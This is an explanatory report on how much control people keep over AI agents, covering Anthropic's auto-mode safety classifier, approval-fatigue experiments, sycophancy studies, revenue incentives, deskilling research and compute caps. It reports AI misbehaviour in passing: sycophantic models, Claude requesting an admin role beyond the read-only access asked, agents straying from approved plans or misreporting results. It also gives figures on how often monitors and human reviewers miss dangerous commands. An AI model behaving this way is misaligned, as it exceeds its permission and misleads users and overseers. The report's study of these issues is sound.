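These data are limited evidence about other assistants. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so automatic approval may have risen partly because of who stayed, rather than because anyone changed their mind. Most of these users were also writing software, which they can test before releasing it, whereas a patient who lets an agent choose a treatment cannot test it first. Anthropic nevertheless advises governments against requiring approval of every action, which would slow down the agents it sells, arguing that the requirement would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

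### The end of step-by-step approval

Six months later, Anthropic acted on this view. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in "auto mode", unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI system, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

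On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The change therefore reached many people who do not write software, but all the usage data Anthropic published to support the change came from Claude Code.

Many programmers had already loosened their settings. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Almost half had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Few of these rules were narrow, since 5% of users allowed any command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

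Users who still saw permission prompts approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They were more willing to say no when deciding what the agent should set out to do than when approving individual commands.

Auto mode limits the AI more for programmers who had turned off all the prompts, but less for those who read each one. Anthropic argues that it is safer than the way people typically used the prompts, citing among other things an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Auto mode is also good for business. Teams that adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes per user, though the teams keenest to adopt it may already have been more productive.

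Anthropic used to charge customers on these plans for the extra computing the classifier uses. It stopped in August, so customers no longer save money by turning the classifier off.

### What the public and workers say they want

Most people outside programming say that AI should not make the final decision. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

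Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July and August 2026 had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About a third would let it assist with hiring, but roughly half opposed any use of AI in such decisions.

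People are slightly more relaxed about AI handling their own errands than about institutions using it to make decisions about them. In Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, 77% wanted to approve an agent's actions first, and one in ten were comfortable with full independence. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, paid for the survey. Technology newsletter readers were stricter in eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*. Almost 73% wanted an agent on their work computer only to make suggestions, and 3.5% would give it broad access with approval for sensitive actions. These readers chose to respond, so their answers do not represent anyone else, but they were very likely familiar with AI.

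The people who use AI most are far more willing to delegate tasks to it. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,126 Americans.

| Would definitely or probably let AI | People who use AI at least daily | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the price of a major purchase without oversight | 52% | 8% |
| Choose the news they see each day without oversight | 47% | 4% |
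| Set their tasks and schedule at work | 69% | 14% |
| Evaluate their performance at work | 59% | 8% |

Using AI may make people trust it, or people who trust it may use it more. A single survey can't show which. If use does build trust, the majority who now favor human control will shrink as daily use spreads. That trust would not necessarily come from knowing more about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they correctly judged only 49% of a set of statements about it, barely more than the 48% for all respondents.

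#### Workers

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own jobs in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a study done before the recent jump in what agents can do. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether losing it might threaten their job, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do it for them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting AI to do a task was to free up time for more valuable work.

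Shao and colleagues also asked workers how people and AI should share each task, from 1 (AI does everything) to 5 (AI cannot work without continuous human involvement). In 45.2% of the 104 occupations, the most common answer was the middle level, an equal partnership. These answers mix what workers want with what they thought AI could do in early 2025, because the question asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". Among workers who expressed concerns about AI, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, and only 16% said it lacked human qualities. Some of the apparent demand for an assistant may therefore disappear as AI becomes more reliable.

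Workers often have little say in whether they use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference surveys don't cover what happens once an employer has installed a system and decided who is accountable for its mistakes.

#### Wishes compared with behaviour

People delegate more to AI than they say. Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals. In the general sample, 65% described AI's main role in their work as helping them, and 35% as doing tasks for them. Claude's usage records at the time showed a nearly even split, with 47% helping and 49% doing tasks. The interviewees may not have been typical Claude users, and some people rework Claude's answers after closing the chat, which the records would not show. But the interviews also contain similar gaps between what people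 said and what they did. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the division at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

Only a minority of people use fully independent AI agents. The consulting firm EY surveyed people across 23 markets for *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) and found that 16% had used AI that acted without human intervention in the previous six months. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports that about 10% had used agents to buy things, roughly the same share as say they are comfortable doing so.

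Much of the apparent conflict between what users say they want and what they do disappears when goals are separated from steps. Programmers stop approving commands one by one but still reject plans, and the public accepts AI help with a hiring decision but not an AI that makes it. Both groups want to decide what happens and are happy to skip the details. Few people therefore want a product that asks about everything. The danger is that a detail sometimes turns out to be a decision the user would want to make, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file while tidying a folder.

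### What ChatGPT asks about

OpenAI requires the user's approval before its personal agents, called dots, spend money. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that dots can use to shop for a user. A dot can find a product and prepare the order by itself. The user then reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The agent pays with a token and never receives the card number, so a malicious web page could not trick it into revealing the number.

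This is level 4 on the five-level scale of autonomy, where the user is an approver. It resembles the rule for the translator's assistant, which may prepare a payment but not send it. OpenAI launched the service in November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It does not intend to keep the checks as they are. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time.

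Anthropic and OpenAI thus moved in different directions within a few weeks, but they were dealing with different numbers of decisions. A household that buys ten things a week through an agent has to scan a finger ten times, while a programmer may face dozens of prompts in an afternoon, most of them about steps that are easy to undo. Approval takes little effort when requests are rare and the user can understand them, as with purchases.

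It is less clear that many people want to buy things this way. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, as Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) recounts. By March, the company had a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products instead.

### How revenue shapes an assistant

According to Inquisitr, ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and nearly 100 million of them, or about 8%, pay. A company in this position has to cover the cost of serving the rest from subscriptions, investors or some other source of income, and each source gives it a reason to build a different kind of assistant.

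With a flat subscription, the company earns

(monthly price − monthly cost of use) × months until the customer cancels

A company that sells subscriptions gains nothing from pushing a particular product, which makes subscriptions the safest of the common business models for the user. But the company makes more money by keeping customers, and a customer who can no longer write a difficult email alone will hesitate to cancel. It also makes more money when answers cost less to produce, unless it sells larger plans to people who use more, in which case agents that run for hours give users a reason to upgrade.

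Under payment per finished task, customers pay only for results, which sounds fairer, but the company risks losing its fee each time the assistant asks the user a question. Suppose a company charges €2 per finished task, and each question carries a 5% chance that the user never replies. With ten questions per task, about 60 of every 100 tasks get finished, and the company earns €120. With two questions, about 90 get finished, and it earns €180. The company will want to drop the other eight questions, including any that protect the user. If it also had to pay for the damage from botched tasks, it would keep those eight questions whenever dropping them caused more than €60 of damage per 100 tasks.

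An assistant paid by commission earns more when its users spend more. A user with a broken washing machine might be able to repair it for €80 or replace it for €500. An assistant that earns 3% on purchases makes €15 if the user buys a new machine and nothing if a local mechanic repairs the old one. Chaya Nayak, OpenAI's product lead for monetization and payments, described the Wallet as the next step after product discovery. When people find something they are excited to buy, she said, "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint". For many purchases that is what the user wants, but it is not much help to someone who would be better off with a repair.

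Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that depends on advertising earns more from a 20-minute conversation than from a one-minute answer. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects AI helpers to replace search engines and social media feeds as the main place where companies persuade customers and make money from them. He also warns of AI-generated entertainment that companies tailor to one person's compulsions, using that person's reactions to shape the next instalment.

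Approval rules offer little protection from this, because an assistant that asks before every purchase can still choose which three products to show the user based on what benefits the company.

### Why people like assistants that flatter them

An assistant can also please its user at the user's expense. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models of the time for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people and flatter them. When asked for personal advice, the models on average endorsed what the user had done about 50% more than human advisers did.

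One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

Two experiments then tested the effect on people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a flattering AI model or a more neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

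The experiments are about people's preferences, which will not have changed much, even if current models flatter less than those of 2025. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb flattery while it brings users back, and that training models on users' ratings can make flattery worse.

#### Conversations that weaken judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real use. The study searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three ways a conversation could weaken someone's control over their own life. It could distort their beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In one recurring pattern, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them unchanged and came back for the next message.

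Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Milder cases were concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

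Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got better ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that the person had acted against their own values. "It wasn't me" was a typical remark about a message Claude had drafted. People who had come to believe something false and acted on it still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

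These ratings are limited evidence. Only some users leave them, they apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging answer. Ratings also don't directly determine a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the program that scores answers during training, on 360 conversations written to invite bad advice. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such advice was. Anthropic's training evidently didn't fully reproduce users' taste for flattery, but it didn't correct for it either.

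Of the 81,000 Claude users Anthropic interviewed for a study, 21.9% were concerned about losing autonomy and 16.3% about their minds getting weaker, according to the technology news site DIGIT. But it is hard to notice either one happening during a pleasant conversation.

Tool restrictions and permission prompts would not have prevented any of these problems. A chatbot with no tools can write the message to the partner, and the user gives final approval by pressing send. The effects may also extend to how people supervise agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that exchanges people find helpful can weaken the independence and scepticism they need to oversee an AI system.

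### Assistants with a legal duty to the user

Aguirre's answer to misaligned incentives is a loyal assistant with a fiduciary duty to its user. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, must put the client's interests before their own. *Keep the Future Human* argues that nobody would accept a human assistant who secretly worked for someone else, and that people should not accept an AI assistant that spies on, manipulates or extracts money from them for its provider. Public bodies, nonprofits and certified companies would offer these assistants, and the limits on the assistants' abilities would depend on the task and its risks. Aguirre concedes that assistants are likely to become less loyal if nobody intervenes.

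An assistant's loyalty to its user is separate from the limits on what it may do. An agent could be perfectly loyal while running someone's finances without asking, and one that asks about everything could still be working for an advertiser. A bounded assistant needs both loyalty and limits, because approving a recommendation gives the user little control if someone has paid to have it recommended.

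#### What comes near it

Automated investment services in the United States show that a company can make money from a narrow automated assistant while owing its users a legal duty of loyalty. Companies such as Betterment and Wealthfront use software to manage people's savings, and because they register as investment advisers, they owe their clients a fiduciary duty. They charge around 0.25% of the investment a year, or $25 on $10,000.

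Companies under this duty may still be tempted to profit at their clients' expense. In 2022 Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over its automated adviser, which it had advertised as free of advisory fees. The service kept part of each client's money in cash, from which Schwab's bank profited. According to the regulator, Schwab's own analysis showed that clients would usually have earned more with less cash. The regulator was able to bring a case because of the duty.

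In 2013 Britain banned commissions on new retail investment advice, which removed the payment instead of asking advisers to ignore it. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI that distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm. That is a much lower standard than loyalty, since an assistant that recommends the second-best washing machine for a commission would probably comply.

A general assistant is harder to hold to a duty than an investment service, because "the user's interests" cover so much more. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want to hear that they were right, and a loyal assistant would have to decide whether it serves them better to comfort them or to suggest they apologise. If it decides for them, it takes over the kind of judgement that Sharma and colleagues want to leave with the user. A workable duty would probably focus on conflicts of interest, which outsiders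 can test for. An inspector could give an assistant the same request twice, swap the commissions on two products in between, and see whether the recommendation changed.

#### Whether one could pay its way

Suppose a provider can earn €60 a year per user from commissions and advertising. A competitor with the same costs that forgoes this income to stay loyal to its users would have to charge €5 a month more. The extra fee is worth paying if it saves the user from one unnecessary €500 purchase every eight years. But users see the €5 on every bill and never see the purchase they avoided.

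Customers may not recognise the better product. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to the assistant that flattered them, so a loyal assistant that sometimes disagreed could score worse. Certification by an independent tester would help. So would a right to move an assistant's memory to another provider, since few people will switch if they have to explain their lives all over again. Employers, insurers or governments could pay for people who won't pay themselves, though each would bring its own interests.

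An assistant that serves its user's interests also needs businesses to let it use their platforms. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers already ban AI agents. They may have good reasons, such as preventing fraud, but a shop that makes its money from impulse purchases also has a reason to block an assistant that buys only what is on the user's list.

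## Whether a person who approves actions is in control

Even a loyal assistant makes mistakes, so a bounded assistant asks its user before it does anything important. This protects the user only if the user would notice a bad request and refuse it. Before Anthropic made automatic checking the default in Claude Code, it tested how often people notice and refuse bad requests, and people did very badly.

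### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They received ordinary permission prompts as they worked. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

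The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. That rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic also reports how far the two overlapped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
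|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped only 6 commands that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%).

A person is a weaker backup to the software check than the 13.6% refusal rate suggests. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check. They would have refused about 16 if people and software missed commands for unrelated reasons, so the commands that the software missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

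These figures are limited evidence about ordinary work because the testers had no files of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

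Anthropic sells the product it tested. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the results in August 2026, accepted that constant approval does not keep people safe. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions in a row. It is hard to avoid because real danger is rare, and few people could stay alert through many hours of harmless prompts. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes five seconds. A programmer would then read prompts for about 14 hours to see one dangerous command, and would need about 100 hours to stop one if they refused at the testers' average rate.

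A high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness, because most of the commands that Claude Code users approve are probably safe. The experiment is more informative than the approval rate because every tester who approved the planted command was wrong to do so.

Fatigue explains only part of the result, since even early in a session people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood what the command would do. Others may have assumed the agent had a good reason for it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Asking less often would help with fatigue but not with either of these problems. The user also has to be able to judge the request, as the self-employed translator can with the payment to her accountant.

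### When software does the checking

With an automatic check, the user no longer refuses individual actions and knows less about what the agent is doing. Judging by the experiment, the user loses little protection, because refusals were rare. But somebody still has to decide what counts as dangerous, and in auto mode that is largely Anthropic, which also makes the agent.

Users keep some influence over the check because they can add to the actions it must never allow and can switch it off. The check can also keep an agent within its instructions better than a distracted person would. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check blocked the attempt because the role allowed more than the person had asked for.

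A user in this position controls the agent somewhat as a passenger controls a lift. The passenger picks the floor and can press the emergency button, but relies on engineers and inspectors to make sure the brakes work. This arrangement is reasonable for lifts because the inspectors do not work for the manufacturer. An outside body could similarly inspect the agent's automatic checks by planting dangerous commands and counting how many get through.

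Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use, although its own experiment gives little reason to expect them to do this well unless reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Doctors with access scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access kept the final say but made almost no use of the better diagnoses available to them.

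In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, the combination worked much better. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The help may have been easier to use because looking for signs of cancer in an image is a much narrower task than diagnosing a patient from their whole history.

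### Approving plans instead of steps

Claude Code users who approve 97% of single prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Plans may be easier to judge. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a photo collection, and it proposes to delete duplicates and keep the smallest copy of each picture. The owner can see at once that this would throw away the best versions, but might not understand the line of code that carries it out. The owner also has only one plan to read, and rejecting it wastes little because the agent has not started work.

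The 39% does not show that people catch dangerous plans. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, and they may also do it because they have thought of a better idea. Anthropic planted no bad plans among the good ones, so nobody knows how many its users would have missed.

Programmers had already moved towards planning by the summer of 2025. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. These developers set limits before the work began, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent, split large jobs into small ones and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent at work. One had found that when an agent went wrong halfway through a task, correcting it did not work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the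 request and start again.

Many of the developers also treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent then did. "I just look at the plan," one said. This saves a lot of reading, but agents do not always follow their plans, and another developer complained that they sometimes go off on a tangent. Approving a plan therefore lets a person decide what the agent should do, but tests or automatic checks are still needed to establish whether the agent did it.

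People can miss errors even when they have a say in the plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that let them edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. When the task was to order a pizza, one participant, who had added garlic puffs and fries, believed the agent's record, which listed three items in the basket although there were only two.

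Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In a separate test of other designs, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. All these groups were small, but the results point to a weakness in plan approval, since a sensible plan can make a bad result more convincing.

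### How oversight can wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI makes people worse at supervising it. They start from "Ironies of automation", a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The more an automatic system does, the less its operator practises the work and knows about the current situation. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Someone who has not adjusted the pressure in a chemical plant by hand for a year may have to do it in an emergency.

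In their account, much the same happens to people who use agents. An agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so its user turns to shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. The user also does less of the work, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake, and beginners may never acquire it.

The decline could then affect how the AI is trained, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals would teach agents to write more of them, and supervision would weaken further. This last step is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues do not point to a product in which it has happened. It is plausible, though, because people also give higher ratings to AI that flatters them.

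Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

Even if they are right, the results of supervised work need not get worse. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of 100 tasks and its user misses half of these mistakes, five get through per 1,000 tasks. If a better agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of 1,000 tasks and its inattentive user misses 95% of them, about one gets through per 1,000 tasks, so the user is safer despite being a much worse supervisor. The danger is greatest where one missed mistake could be catastrophic, or where the person may have to do the work without the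 AI.

### Studies of lost skill

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from four centres in Poland. In late 2021 they introduced a system that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. The doctors had the system on some days and worked without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

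That is a large fall in a short time, but the study was not an experiment with a control group. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but there may have been others. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure did not change.

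The study also does not show that patients would be better off without AI. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. The loss of skill would matter mainly when the system was unavailable or missed something.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

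| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse than before. A moderate loss is still possible, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

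Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would be better news for doctors than for people who supervise AI, because the supervisors keep using it.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, though they cover only a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three with 1,222 people. In the second, participants solved 11 fraction problems, and some could ask an AI system for help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%.

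How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as people who had no AI. All these groups had done about equally well on a test at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less willing to make an effort.

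AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which Anthropic researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers without the assistant averaged 67%, while those with it averaged 50% and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to supervise a coding agent.

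There is little evidence yet about the effects of using AI for years. The nearest case is a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Sánchez concludes that the medical studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is, which is a fair judgement of the evidence in other fields too.

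### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in pauses that make people think, and that employers rotate staff and have them practise without AI. Most of these ideas come from older research on automation, and few researchers have tested them on people who supervise agents.

#### Well-placed pauses

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested pauses with 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Before deciding, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

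People who thought about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, but did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who thought about assumptions were less accurate than those who answered no questions. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful. Pausing to answer questions can evidently feel useful without improving judgement, so designers need to measure its effect on errors.

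Another approach is to choose better moments for a check. Suppose each step of a task takes *s* minutes, the agent makes a mistake in a share *p* of steps, and a check takes the user *c* minutes. If the user checks every *k* steps, checking costs *c*/*k* minutes per step. A mistake wastes about *k*/2 steps of work before the user finds it, which costs *p* × *s* × *k*/2 minutes per step. The total is lowest when

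*k* = √(2*c* / (*p* × *s*))

If each step and each check takes one minute, and the assistant makes mistakes in 2% of steps, the user should check every 10 steps. If the mistake rate falls to 0.02%, checking every 100 steps is enough.

*When Should Users Check?* (2026) describes a fuller model of this kind and a test with 48 people. Checks during the task cut the time it took by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. This is good evidence that a few well-timed checks can save work. It is weaker evidence about safety, because checks that save time may not catch dangerous actions. My simplified formula assumes that the user notices every mistake and can undo it, so a payment still needs its own check beforehand.

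#### Breaks and rotation

Employers could limit how long anyone supervises an agent, or move people between supervision and other work. Mitchell and colleagues cite the rules that limit American pilots' hours. The approval experiment suggests that either change would help somewhat, since people caught more of the dangerous commands early in a session. But even if a break fully restored a tester's attention, the tester would still refuse only about 17% of them.

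An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Airport security already tests its staff with false images of dangerous items in baggage. The method measures attention directly, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse the results to monitor and judge their staff.

#### Practice without AI

Working without the system on certain days may not be enough to maintain a person's skill. The doctors in the Polish study still did some colonoscopies without AI, and those were the procedures in which they found less. People may need more deliberate practice, with feedback on what they missed.

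People could also try a task before asking for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people asked for more help when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. The paper recommends systems that encourage a first attempt or give partial hints. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this advice, but neither experiment tested whether making people try first would protect their skills.

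Training people to be sceptical of AI may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, says in the article that Scientific American reprinted that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Setting goals and being able to stop

One reply is that approving each action was never a good test of control. A person who hires a builder decides what to build, sets a budget and can end the contract, but does not approve each step of the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers working in a similar way. They argue that supervision includes the limits and plans people set beforehand, and that people will always need shortcuts because agents do too much for anyone to follow.

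This describes control better than a count of approvals does, and it fits what people seem to be good at. But being able to stop an agent is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. The developers who rarely watched their agents could have stopped them at any moment, but would often have seen no reason to. Stopping an agent also comes too late if it has already done something that nobody can reverse. A person who sets goals and then looks away therefore depends on limits that work without their attention, such as a bank's daily payment limit of €500.

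Setting goals takes knowledge too. One of the developers released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". This developer chose the goal, read the work and could have stopped it at any point, but did not know Go well enough to tell good code from bad. The translator is better able to judge her accountant's invoice, because she knows who the accountant is and what work they did. She will still know this after years of letting an assistant prepare the payments.

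## Whether limits on AI assistants could be enforced

The translator's approvals protect her only as long as her assistant has to ask for them. Her provider could drop the requirement in an update, and a competitor could sell her an agent that never had it. To keep assistants bounded across an economy, someone must be able to check the limits and punish those who break them. Aguirre proposes doing this through caps on computing power, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and licences that become harder to get as a system approaches AGI.

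### Counting and capping computing power

Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because it depends on physical chips. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Aguirre would make developers report any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train or runs at more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. He would ban anything above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total or 10<sup>20</sup> per second. The cap on total FLOP limits how capable a system can become, and the cap on FLOP per second limits how fast it can work.

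By his estimate, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second is roughly what 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do, so the speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 of them. Running flat out, they would reach the total cap in

10<sup>27</sup> / 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

The count includes everything that went into an answer, so if a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total includes the training of the large one. But discarded trial models don't count, so a developer could train 20 models just under the cap and keep the best. The count also stops wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the data, and companies would argue over what is significant.

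A standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the counting rules, and a national regulator would collect the reports. Later, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites would receive them too.

The cap would weaken as training methods improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the leading models, a cap meant to hold capability steady would have to fall after *t* years to

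10<sup>27</sup> / 2.5<sup>*t*</sup>

After five years that is about 10<sup>25</sup>, the level at which he would now require only a report. He accepts that a cap might not stay useful for long and would let the international agency lower it.

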